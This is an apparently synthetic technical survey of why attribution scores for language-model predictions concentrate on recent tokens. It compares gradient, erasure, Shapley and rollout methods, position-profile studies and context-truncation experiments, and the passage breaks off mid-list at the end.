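# Recency Bias in Attributions of Language Model Predictions

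## How words in a context are scored, and three explanations of the recency pattern

A language model computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Attribution methods score each word in the text by how much it contributed to a particular prediction, and researchers use the scores to work out why a model wrote what it wrote. Very often the high scores are concentrated at the end of the text. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) reports that for next-word prediction, scores peaked sharply on the most recent words in every model it examined, and were also somewhat elevated on the earliest words.

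Such a peak may mean that the model uses little beyond the last few words. It can also come from the arithmetic of the scoring method, from overlap among the words, or from the choice of which number to explain. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how the model produces its prediction and what each scoring method computes.

### From a context to the next token

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) tests verb agreement with the example "The key to the cabinets". The next word should be "is", because the subject is "key", but the plural "cabinets" just before it may lead a model to predict "are".

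A decoder, the type of transformer network behind GPT-2 and Llama, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. Starting from these embeddings, the model keeps one vector per position, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. First, attention heads at position $i$ compute weights over positions 1 to $i$ and add a weighted sum of the (transformed) vectors at those positions to the vector at $i$. Then a feed-forward network processes each position separately and adds its output. The attention is causal, meaning that a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so "cabinets" can receive information from every word before it, including "key", but not the other way round.

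After the last layer $L$ comes a single matrix multiplication. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it,

$$f(x) = x_n^L W_U,$$

where $x_n^L$ is the final vector at the last position $n$ and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The result is one number, a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total.

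Only the last position enters that formula, so "key" can influence the choice between "is" and "are" only if attention heads carried information from position 2 to position 5, directly or through the positions between. The embedding of "cabinets" is already at position 5, as the starting value of the vector from which the model computes the logits. This gives the last token an advantage, though not necessarily a large one, because many layers of attention can bring in a great deal of information from other positions.

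### The methods and what they need

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes an attribution as one score per input position for a single prediction. The scores are signed if the method separates tokens that pushed the prediction up from tokens that pushed it down. Computing an attribution requires first choosing a target score, a baseline and a unit. The target score is the number to explain, such as the logit or log-probability of the predicted token. The baseline stands in for an absent token. The unit can be a token, a word or a sentence. Below, $f$ is the target score, $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, and $x'_i$ is its baseline.

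The gradient norm is the simplest:

$$A_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert$$

It measures how strongly the score reacts to a tiny nudge of token $i$'s embedding. It needs no baseline, and since it is never negative it cannot distinguish support from opposition. Gradient times input takes the dot product with the embedding itself:

$$A_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i$$

This is a linear estimate of how much the score would fall if the embedding were reduced to zero, so it implicitly uses a zero embedding as the baseline.

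Both methods use the slope at one point, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a small function on which that fails. It rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so the input gets no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from baseline to input:

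$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The score for token $i$ is the part of the total change in the model's score that comes from that token as the whole input moves from the baseline to its actual value. For the small function, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half, and multiplying it by 2 gives the correct answer, 1. The token scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero embedding as the baseline. However, a row of zero vectors is not a text, and it is unclear how a model will behave on one.

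Erasure dispenses with slopes:

$$A_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Erasure scores token $i$ by how much the target score drops when the token is removed. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed the idea for anything from one dimension of a word vector to a whole phrase, and used cases where a removal improved the model's decision to find inputs that the model wrongly relied on. Removing a token requires choosing a baseline. Abnar and Zuidema replace the token with an unknown-word symbol. Deleting it outright also shifts every later token one position towards the front. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) avoids any single substitute. It compares the log-probability of a response given the full prompt with its log-probability when the token could have been anything in the vocabulary, weighting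 each candidate by the probability the model gives it in that position.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint profit among the people who earned it. With $D$ for the set of all tokens and $v(S)$ for the target score when only the tokens in $S$ are present,

$$A_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the gain from adding token $i$, averaged over every order in which the tokens could be added. A context of twenty tokens has more than a million subsets, so for longer texts one has to estimate the value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) counts 24 distinct algorithms for this, which differ in how they estimate the value and how they remove a feature.

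Attention rollout works from the attention weights alone. Let $M^l$ be the matrix of weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $I$ the identity matrix, which represents the residual path:

$$R = \hat M^L \cdots \hat M^1, \qquad \hat M^l = \tfrac12 M^l + \tfrac12 I$$

The last row of $R$ gives the proportion of the final vector that would come from each token if every layer kept half of each vector and replaced the other half with an attention-weighted average of the vectors. Suppose there are two tokens and the later one always attends equally to both. After one layer, 3/4 of the later token's vector comes from itself and 1/4 from the earlier token; after two layers, the shares are 9/16 and 7/16. The earlier token's share keeps growing with depth because the first token can attend only to itself. Abnar and Zuidema, who tested rollout on a network without causal masking, warn of this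 bias towards initial tokens in a decoder.

Rollout also has no target score. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this point for image classifiers, where the result is the same whichever class scores highest. Likewise, in a language model, rollout gives the context words the same scores whether the prediction being explained is "is" or "are". The product also leaves out the feed-forward and normalisation steps, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words like "influence" only for propagation through attention, not for what actually happens to the model's vectors.

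### Where the methods agree

Consider a model so simple that nobody would need to explain it:

$$f = 2\,x_{\text{near}} + 1\,x_{\text{far}}$$

Both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, so the score is 3. Gradient times input gives $2 \times 1 = 2$ for the near word and $1 \times 1 = 1$ for the far one. Integrated gradients give the same values because the slopes are the same everywhere along the path. Erasing the near word lowers the score by 2, from 3 to 1, and erasing the far word lowers it by 1, from 3 to 2. The Shapley values are also 2 and 1, because the near word raises the score by 2 whether it is added first (from 0 to 2) or second (from 1 to 3), and the far word raises it by 1 in either order.

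The gradient norm also agrees, but only because the inputs equal 1. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a financial example in which future capital is 1.05 times a first investment of $100,000 plus 10 times a second investment of $1,000. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher, which is the right ranking for deciding where to put the next dollar. Gradient times input ranks the first investment higher, because it measures how much of the future capital came from each investment, $105,000 and $10,000.

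Ancona and colleagues also prove that gradient times input, integrated gradients, one-at-a-time erasure and two related methods give the same scores on a linear model with a zero baseline. The model must behave linearly for the scores in every group of inputs to sum to the effect of removing that group, because one number per input cannot represent interactions between inputs. They saw this linear behavior in a very shallow network that classified film reviews, where each word contributed to the output more or less regardless of its context.

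Now suppose the score is the smaller of the two inputs instead of their sum. The near word's input is 1, the far word's is 3, and the baseline is still 0.

| Method | $2\,x_{\text{near}} + x_{\text{far}}$: near, far | $\min(x_{\text{near}}, x_{\text{far}})$: near, far | Near word's share in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 100% |
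| Erasure | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 50% |
| Shapley values | 2, 1 | ½, ½ | 50% |

The rows use the same model and the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave the minimum function as an example, find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer integrated gradients or Shapley values here, and it is hard to see what fact about the function would settle the choice. If the near word has the value 3 and the far word has the value 1, integrated gradients shift all the credit to the far word, while Shapley values still give each word half.

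Even in a linear model, the choice of baseline can distort scores as much as non-linearity does. If the near word's baseline in the linear model is 1 instead of 0, its score becomes $2 \times (1-1) = 0$ under every method that accepts a baseline, and the far word gets all the credit. Chen and colleagues show the same effect in a model that includes a person's sex. With a zero baseline, being male scores 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if an equivalent model codes them as 1. When two attributions of one prediction disagree, either the model is non-linear around that input, or the two calculations measure different things or use different baselines. Language models are practically always non-linear around the input.

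### Measuring the recency pattern

The recency pattern is a large share of attribution on the last few tokens before the prediction, whatever the cause. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, put a number on it:

$$\text{recency share} = \frac{\text{sum of scores on the last 20\% of positions}}{\text{sum of scores on all positions}}$$

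In a ten-word context where the last two words score 0.3 each and the other eight score 0.05 each, the last two words' share of the total score is 0.6. If the scores were spread evenly, their share would be 0.2.

The last 20 per cent of a context is two words if the context has ten and two hundred if it has a thousand, so shares from contexts of different lengths are not comparable. Unless one takes absolute values first, negative scores can bring the denominator close to zero and push the share above 1. The share also depends on how the tokeniser splits words. A rare final word split into four pieces could fill the last fifth of a short context by itself. Rahimi and colleagues sum the scores of the pieces into word scores before they compute anything else.

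They also apply a version of integrated gradients to the vectors inside the model, layer by layer, with the next-token logit as target and zero embeddings as baseline. In the early layers of four models, the share is about 0.3 to 0.4. In the final layer, nearly all of the score falls on the last word, because no other final-layer vector enters the logits. By then, the last word's vector also holds information that attention has gathered from earlier words. The score therefore belongs to a position in the network, and it would be a mistake to credit it to the word that was originally there.

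The value 0.2 is only an arithmetic reference point. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) treats a uniform spread over three sentence positions as showing no position bias, which is a sensible convention for comparing methods. But in running text, the word just before a gap usually narrows down what can follow more than a word forty places back does, so a model that had learned this would show a share well above 0.2 even under a perfect method.

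### What could produce it

The last possibility is local reliance, where the model's output actually depends mostly on nearby tokens. If so, changing or removing distant words should leave the prediction roughly unchanged, and an attribution that favours recent words is correct.

An estimator artefact is a feature of the scores that comes from the method rather than from the model's dependence on its input. The flat function above and the near word that loses all its credit when its baseline changes are both examples. Artefacts do not always favour recent words, as rollout's drift towards the first token shows. One sign of an artefact is that the recency share changes when a different method is applied to the same model. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence that there is no artefact, because methods can share a flaw. *Explanation Bias is a Product* found that several methods applied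 to the text classifier BERT largely agreed in leaning slightly towards the last sentence, but this lean could come from BERT as easily as from the methods.

Feature dependence means that tokens carry overlapping information or act jointly, so credit can be divided among them in several ways. In the minimum function, two words act jointly because neither has any effect without the other. When a name occurs both early and late in a passage, the two occurrences carry overlapping information. A high recency share may then reflect a convention for splitting credit. The model does use the recent word, but it would be wrong to conclude that it does not use the distant one.

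These explanations can all apply to the same prediction, to different degrees. The recency pattern also depends on which score is attributed. After "The key to the cabinets", the nearby words largely determine that a verb comes next, and "key" determines that it should be singular. The logit of "is" reflects both. Ferrando and colleagues describe this as a general limitation, because a single token's score mixes grammatical correctness with how well the meaning fits. Some researchers therefore attribute the difference between two candidates' scores instead (contrastive attribution). Someone studying number agreement who attributed the logit of "is" might see a strong recency pattern even if the method were faithful and the model handled agreement well.

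Faithfulness here means the degree to which an attribution matches what the model's output depends on, whereas plausibility is the degree to which it matches what a human reader would have picked out. Someone who knows grammar will want "key" to score highly, but if the model is about to write "are", a faithful attribution may well credit "cabinets". Faithfulness is also hard to check. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished faults in the model from faults in the attribution method, or either from the side effects of altering the input. Even a sound test may favour different methods at different settings. When Ancona and colleagues blanked out pixels of a handwritten digit in order of their scores, the ranking from erasure lowered the network's output faster at first, but the ranking from integrated gradients lowered it faster after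 about twenty pixels.

The right way to debug a model depends on which explanation holds. Suppose an assistant ignores an instruction at the top of a long prompt, and an attribution puts nearly all the credit on the final sentence. If the cause is local reliance, the fault is in the model, and moving the instruction closer to the end or training on longer dependencies might help. If the pattern is an estimator artefact, those changes are wasted effort and the cause of the failure is still unknown. If the cause is feature dependence, it makes sense to score the instruction as a block, or together with whatever repeats it later. And if the target score was the probability of some routine word in the reply, the attribution had little to do with the instruction. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) counts debugging among the main uses of attribution and defines influence as the effect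 of removing tokens on what the model generates. By that definition, an engineer can test the instruction's influence directly by removing it and seeing whether the reply changes, though this takes a lot of compute.

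## Where attributions fall in ordinary text

An attribution explains a single prediction, so a high score for the last word may only mean that the word was unusually informative in that context. To test whether recent words generally receive higher scores, researchers compute attributions for many predictions and average the scores by position. The resulting position profiles are the most direct evidence that the recency pattern is common.

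### Ten-word windows

Rahimi and colleagues moved a ten-word window along each text, one word at a time, and computed attributions for the next-token prediction in every window. They did this so that their profiles would not depend on which words occurred where. If every input began with a new sentence, the first position would mostly hold the kinds of words that tend to open sentences. With the moving window, each word enters at position 10, is at position 9 in the next window, and leaves after position 1. They dropped the words near the edges of the text that did not appear at all ten positions, so the average at each position covers the same words.

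They did this with GPT-2 (124 million parameters, 12 layers) and with GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, which have 32 layers each. The texts were two transcribed spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific abstracts, each 310 to 957 words long. As a control, they added a copy of one story with its words in random order.

Their scores are a form of conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced to extend integrated gradients to units inside a network. As the input moves from the baseline to its actual value, every vector inside the network moves too. Conductance measures how much of the change in the output passes through a given unit. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this is the same as applying integrated gradients to the hidden layer,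 along the path that its vectors trace. If $x_j^l$ is the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$, its conductance is

$$C_j^l = \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_j^l} f \cdot \frac{d x_j^l}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input.

With ten-word windows, the recency share is the fraction of attribution that falls on the last two positions. It rose with depth in all four models, from 0.3–0.4 in the early layers to almost 1 in the final layer. The first two positions received less than 0.15 in most layers, but more than 0.25 in the early layers of Llama-3 and GPT-Neo. Profiles from different texts correlated above 0.99 in every layer, even when one text was the scrambled story. Rahimi and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated the analysis on two stories with 50-word windows, replacing Llama-3-8B with the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. They conclude that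 recency is an intrinsic bias of the architecture, "driven primarily by relative position rather than semantic content".

### Why the final layer credits only the last position

The final-layer result follows from the formula for the logits, which contains no final-layer vector except $x_n^L$, the one at the last position:

1. Changing $x_j^L$ at any earlier position $j$ therefore leaves $f$ exactly as it was, so $\nabla_{x_j^L} f = 0$ at every point on the path.
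2. The integral for $C_j^L$ is then zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues list this as a general property: a hidden unit that cannot change the prediction has zero conductance.
3. Completeness holds within each layer, so the last position gets all of $f(x) - f(x')$.

No step depends on the text or on what the model has learned. A decoder with random weights would have the same final-layer profile, and so would one whose predictions did not depend on the last word.

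The rise in earlier layers needs a longer argument, because there the other positions can still affect the output. Consider a toy network with two words and two layers. Each layer adds a copy of the first word's value, which is 1, to the vector at the last position, and the output is the sum of the two copies. The last word's own value is also in that vector, but it has no effect on the output. With a zero baseline, the conductances are:

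| Depth | First position | Last position | Last position's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| After layer 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

The last position's share of the attribution rises steadily with depth, as it does in real models, even though the last word contributes nothing. The rise reflects a change in where the information about the first word is stored.

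Something similar holds for any causal decoder. Take the last two positions together. Whatever is in their vectors can only affect the same two positions in the next layer, because information never moves backwards. Their combined conductance after layer $l+1$ is therefore their conductance after layer $l$ plus whatever arrives from earlier positions:

$$C_{n-1}^{l+1} + C_n^{l+1} = C_{n-1}^{l} + C_n^{l} + \text{inflow from positions } 1 \text{ to } n-2$$

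The total over all positions is the same in every layer, so the share of the last two positions can fall only if the information reaching them from earlier words lowers the target score on balance. A rising recency share is roughly what we should expect from any decoder that uses earlier words.

If the last two positions have 0.35 of the score in an early layer and 1 at the end, then about 0.65 of the score reached them from the eight positions before. This suggests, contrary to the usual reading of the result, that most of the target score depends on information that was still outside the last two positions in the early layers. If the model used only the last two words, their share would be near 1 from the start. The estimate depends on the reliability of conductance and its zero baseline, and positive and negative contributions can cancel within it.

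Rahimi and colleagues give much the same account of the final layers, where recent vectors "already encode the necessary information from earlier tokens". This makes it hard to read their broader conclusion, that recency is the default way these architectures operate, as a claim about words. Their notation is also confusing, because the printed formula multiplies by the embedding of an input word and sums over all the neurons in a layer. By the chain rule, that sum is the gradient with respect to the embedding, so the result would be the word's ordinary integrated gradient, which is the same for every layer. The reported scores differ between layers, so they are most likely conductances of the vectors at each position, which is the standard calculation.

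The same arithmetic affects the comparison of word types. Averaged over all ten positions, nouns, verbs and other content words scored above the even share of 0.1 in early and middle layers, while determiners, prepositions and other function words scored at or below it. The difference faded in later layers. Some fading is unavoidable because, in the final layer, every word scores 1 when it is last in the window and 0 in the other nine positions, so its average is 0.1 whatever kind of word it is. The early difference is more informative because the design doesn't force it. It might still partly reflect the zero baseline, if content words tend to have larger embeddings and so have farther to move from zero.

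### What the scrambled text can show

Shuffling the words destroys syntax and most of the meaning, so a profile that survives it cannot depend on where the meaningful words were. But the correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks, because correlation does not measure the height of a peak. Suppose the last of ten words scores 0.55 and the others 0.05 each in natural text, while in scrambled text the last word scores 0.19 and the others 0.09 each. Both profiles sum to 1 and their correlation is exactly 1, yet the last word has lost almost two thirds of its share. Rahimi and colleagues also plot the scrambled profiles, which have similar peaks, and comparing the recency shares would show how similar they are. In the final layer, the profile is the same for all texts by construction.

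Even perfect stability could have several causes. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that the architecture is responsible. Training could also be, because a model that has learned from billions of words of ordinary text to rely on the preceding word may keep doing so when the text is shuffled. This is more likely because the attribution target is the logit of the token the model itself predicts, so even in shuffled text the attribution explains a prediction based on the words the model was given. Comparing trained and untrained models of the same design would help separate these two causes.

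Stability could also come from the method. If conductance adds the same positional slant to every profile, it will appear in all eight texts and in the scrambled one. Rahimi and colleagues used one estimator throughout, so their comparison could not have exposed such a slant. They acknowledge that conductance is an approximation, that it does not establish causal necessity, and that other methods might reveal other aspects of the model.

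### Scores for input words in long contexts

*Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* avoids one of these problems because it scores the input embeddings, and so actual words. Its main data come from eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel in a brain scanner, one word every half second. The researchers used the internal vectors of language models to predict the recorded brain activity, and compared the words that mattered for this with the words that mattered for predicting the next word. For next-word prediction, they attributed the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the actual next word. The contexts were up to 736 words long.

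For each context, the researchers took the smallest set of words that held 60 per cent of the attribution and recorded how far back those words were. The next-word peaks at the two ends of the context come from this measure. The height of a peak is the proportion of words at that distance that were in the set, not the amount of attribution they received. Few contexts were long enough to have words at the greatest distances, so the peak at the beginning accounts for much less of the total attribution than its height suggests. When the researchers kept only the words holding the top 10 per cent of the attribution, these were mostly very close to the end.

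They also varied the method, comparing integrated gradients, gradient times input and SmoothGrad, which averages attributions over several copies of the input with random noise added. The recency peak appeared with all three. The peak at the beginning was less robust. In Mamba-1.4B, which has no attention, it was missing with integrated gradients but present with the other two. In Llama-3.2-1B, the important words came in waves at regular distances, but these waves disappeared with SmoothGrad, with shorter contexts and with a different set of stories. Someone who used only integrated gradients on one text might have mistaken them for a property of the model. The recency peak is better supported, but all three methods rely on gradients, so they could still share a bias towards recent words.

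Predictions of brain activity gave a different profile from the same models and text. The peak at recent words was broader, and the one at the beginning was usually weaker. So the method alone does not determine a profile's shape. But the difference may not reflect how language models use context. To allow for the slow response of blood flow, the researchers predicted each brain scan from vectors covering the previous four scans, or about sixteen words. Each of those words had its own vector in the calculation, which would by itself widen a recency peak. The main patterns remained when the researchers used only one or two scans, but even one scan covers four words.

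They checked the scores by replacing the highest-scoring words with random words from the chapter, in one version keeping the part of speech the same. This increased the next-word loss substantially, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen words hardly changed it. The test shows that the high-scoring words mattered. But most words chosen at random from a context of several hundred are far from the end, so a method that always gave the highest scores to the last few words, without using the model, could have done well too. Choosing control words about as far from the end as the high-scoring words would have tested whether the scores contain any information beyond position.

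### Following each word through the network

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, address the mixing of words in a position's vector by splitting every vector into one part for each input word, plus a remainder that collects the model's bias terms. After "The key to the cabinets", the vector at the last position would have five such parts, including the contribution from "key".

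To keep the parts separate, each step in the network has to act on them one at a time. Attention allows this once its weights are known, because its output is then a weighted sum. Layer normalisation does too, if every part is divided by the standard deviation of the whole vector. The feed-forward network is not linear, so Oh and Schuler replace its activation function by the tangent line at the value it actually received. The line gives the same output at that point, and its intercept goes into the remainder. At the end, the logits are an exact sum:

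$$z = \sum_{k=1}^{n} z_k + b$$

where $z_k$ is the part from word $k$ and $b$ is the remainder. The importance of word $k$ for the next word $w$ is the log-probability that $w$ loses when one subtracts that part:

$$\Delta\text{LP}_k = \log_2 P(w \mid z) - \log_2 P(w \mid z - z_k)$$

If the probability drops from 1/2 to 1/8, the importance is 2 bits.

Although the sum is exact, the subtraction does not give the effect of deleting the word, because it keeps the attention weights and tangent-line slopes computed with the word present. The model would compute new ones for the shortened text. Suppose the vector at "cabinets" causes an attention head to attend to the subject of the sentence, "key". The decomposition credits "key" with what the head retrieves and gives "cabinets" no credit for directing the head there. It may therefore show less recency than erasure would on the same prediction.

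Oh and Schuler applied the method to OPT, a decoder with about 125 million parameters, on news and other English text. The scores correlated only weakly with attention weights and gradient norms, over more than 160 million word pairs in the larger collection. One reason, Oh and Schuler point out, is that the gradient of the log-probability approaches zero as the probability approaches 1, so gradient norms underrate every context word when the model is confident.

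They then took the most important context word for each of 162,882 predicted words and asked what made its score high. The best predictor was collocation, the tendency of two words to occur together, as with "wedding" and "groom". They measured it by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how much more often a pair occurs than it would if the words were independent. Syntactic dependency, such as the link between a verb and its object, was second. Coreference, where two expressions refer to the same thing, added very little.

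A follow-up went in the other direction and used the scores to find grammatically related words and earlier mentions of the same thing. Oh and Schuler compared the syntactic results with random choice among the preceding words of the sentence, and the coreference results with choosing the most recent word of the same part of speech:

| Relation to the predicted word | Precision of the highest scores | Precision of the simple baseline |
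|---|---|---|
| Adjective modifying a noun | 83% | 36% |
| Parts of a compound | 80% | 40% |
| Verb and direct object | 70% | 22% |
| Earlier mention of a singular proper noun | 61% | 23% |
| Earlier mention for a personal pronoun | 27% | 37% |

Adjectives and compounds have strong collocations, so their high precision may have little to do with syntax. Verbs and direct objects are an exception, with high precision despite weak collocation. The precision for proper nouns comes largely from repetition, since about 69 per cent of those mentions repeat a main word from an earlier one. The scores did worse than the baseline for pronouns, where the earlier mention is usually a different word.

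These relations give a reason to expect genuine reliance on nearby words in ordinary text. In English an adjective usually stands just before its noun, and the parts of a compound are next to each other, so a model that relies on such pairs will often rely on the last word or two. But a name can recur after many sentences, so the useful word may be far away. In Oh and Schuler's regression, distance had a positive coefficient, meaning that the most important word tended to score higher when it was farther back, other things being equal. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* cites their work as evidence of strong recency effects, but this result does not measure recency. Oh and Schuler kept only the top word for each prediction, and a distant word enters that sample only if it scores higher than every nearer one. The coefficient therefore shows that distant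 words can matter a great deal, but not how often they do.

### What a position profile can establish

Averaging attribution scores by position makes distant words look less important than they are. Suppose that half of a model's predictions depend entirely on the last word of a 100-word context, and the other half entirely on one earlier word, which is equally likely to be in any of the other 99 positions. The last position then has an average score of 0.5, about 100 times higher than the 0.005 at every other position, although half the predictions don't depend on the last word at all. This happens because useful nearby words are always in the same few positions, while useful distant words are scattered over many. Summing the scores over all distant positions helps, and so does reporting how much the scores vary from one prediction to the next.

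When scores belong to input words, a profile shows how one method distributes credit on average for a given model, kind of text and target. The recency peak in next-word attributions is well supported in this sense, since it recurs across several models and three gradient methods. Profiles are also useful for comparing results when only one thing changes, such as the method or the target. But average attribution scores don't directly test local reliance, which is a claim about what would happen to the prediction if the distant words were different or absent.

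## How predictions change when distant context is removed

Researchers can test how much a model relies on nearby context without attribution scores, by giving it only the last part of a text and measuring how much worse it predicts the next token. If it predicts as well from the last 200 tokens as from all 2,000, it doesn't need the first 1,800. Erasing distant words one at a time can hide their effect, because the remaining words may carry the same information. Truncation avoids this problem by removing all the distant words at once.

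The usual measure is the loss on the actual next token, which is the token's negative log-probability, in nats if the logarithm is natural. When the loss rises by 1 nat, the token's probability falls by a factor of about 2.7. Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, so a rise of 0.01 nats in the mean loss raises perplexity by about 1 per cent.

### Truncated and shuffled contexts

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, ran this test on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before transformers. An LSTM reads a text word by word and stores what it retains in vectors of fixed size. When the models were given only the last 150 tokens of a news text, or the last 250 of a Wikipedia text, perplexity was within about 1 per cent of its value with the whole preceding text. Changing the size of the network or its training settings changed the perplexity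 but not the number of tokens needed to come this close.

"Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away: How Neural Language Models Use Context" (Khandelwal et al., 2018) also reports experiments that shuffled or replaced context words instead of removing them. Shuffling the words in a 20-token stretch strongly affected an LSTM's predictions when the stretch was within the last 20 tokens, but had far less effect farther back. Shuffling everything beyond the last 50 tokens made no difference. Replacing those distant words with a random passage raised the loss, so the LSTM was still using the words themselves, though not their order. The model used about 10 tokens of context to predict determiners such as "the", but more than 200 to predict infrequent words.

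The LSTMs had never seen shuffled text in training, so some of the extra loss may come from the strangeness of the input. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, dealt with this by training a new transformer for every kind of damage. Their models had the design of GPT-2 and learned from Wikipedia. Lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by roughly 4 per cent. To see where such gains came from, they altered a block of 512 earlier tokens and computed

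$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{loss with altered block} - \text{loss with intact block}}{\text{loss without the block} - \text{loss with intact block}}$$

A share of 0 means that altering the block did not worsen the predictions, and a share of 1 means that altering it worsened them as much as deleting it would have.

| Alteration of the 512-token block | Share lost, predicting the next 256 tokens | Share lost, predicting the 256 after those |
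|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute the 512 tokens before the block | 55% | 69% |

The last row suggests that distant text gives the model more than the topic, because the substitute usually has the same topic. But these figures are all shares of a small total, since losing the whole benefit of the distant block would raise perplexity by only a few per cent.

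O'Connor and Andreas then repeated some of the alterations at test time only, on a model that had not trained on them. Deleting whole classes of words hurt its predictions considerably, although it had done little or no harm to models trained on such text. A rise in loss at test time therefore combines the effects of lost information and unfamiliar input, and erasure scores have the same problem. Retraining does not solve it for someone explaining an existing model, because it measures what some model could learn to use rather than what the existing one uses.

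*Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) returned to testing trained models, now with much longer contexts. It focused on the Routing Transformer, which has 490 million parameters and accepts 8,192 tokens. On books published before 1919, the model's perplexity stopped improving once the context reached about 2,000 tokens. Shuffling the text beyond that point, or replacing it with part of another book, hardly changed average perplexity. In another test, the researchers copied the passage to be predicted into the earlier text. Both models they tested predicted the passage almost perfectly if the copy was within the last 512 tokens, but the copy did not help if it was more than 2,000 tokens back. Distant text did improve some predictions. Words that had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens back became steadily easier to predict as the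 context grew to 8,000 tokens, and predictions on novels improved up to about 5,000.

### Measurements on newer models

Developers train current models specifically to use far longer contexts. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much context Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B needed for individual predictions. They kept only cases where the model, given the full text, ranked the actual next token first by a clear margin. Then they showed the model only the last 32 tokens and lengthened this context step by step until the model again ranked that token first by the same margin. In documents of up to 7,000 tokens, including government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters, 75–80 per cent of the predictions needed no more than the last 96 tokens.

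The selection probably makes this figure somewhat too high for predictions in general. A model is most often right and confident about easy tokens, such as the second half of a split word, which tend to need little context. The measure also ignores changes in the probabilities of other words. When Vakilian and colleagues measured how much text was needed to reproduce the whole distribution over next tokens, short contexts still dominated, but less so. Under a strict criterion, a sizeable group of predictions needed nearly the full text, mainly in shorter documents.

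The study also found signs that models underuse distant text when they need it. Its decoding method compares the predictions from the last 32 tokens with those from the full text. When the two differ enough, it boosts the tokens that the full text made more likely. On questions about long stories, this raised Llama-3-8B's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 24 to 32. The distant text was evidently already influencing the output, but too weakly.

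Average loss keeps falling as context grows, though slowly. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured this in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On web text, loss was still falling at about 10,000 characters, or some 2,000 tokens, with no sign of a plateau, while on poetry it seemed to level off. In one of the models, loss at short contexts nearly reached its final value early in training, while loss at long contexts kept falling.

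To find tokens that depend on text still farther back, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, measured the loss of Llama-3.1-8B on government reports with the full context of up to 32,000 tokens and with only a local chunk of 4,000. They counted a token as long-context if its loss with the full context was below 2 nats and more than 2 nats lower than with the local chunk, which means the full context made the token at least 7.4 times as probable. They then judged the long-context performance of their own models on these tokens alone. A separate measure covered tokens that were fairly easy to predict with the full context but even easier with the local chunk.

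All of these are open models much smaller than the strongest current ones, for which the evidence comes from performance on tasks. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy on long tasks when frequent compaction keeps their contexts short. But compaction replaces older text with a shorter version, so it moves early information closer to the end instead of removing it. The result shows that a model can work with a short context, not that it can ignore what happened early on.

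### Context length probing

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, turned truncation into a score for each token. The procedure has three steps:

1. For one position in a text, compute the distribution over next tokens from the last token alone, from the last two, and so on up to the last 1,023. Call the distribution from the last $c$ tokens $P_c$.
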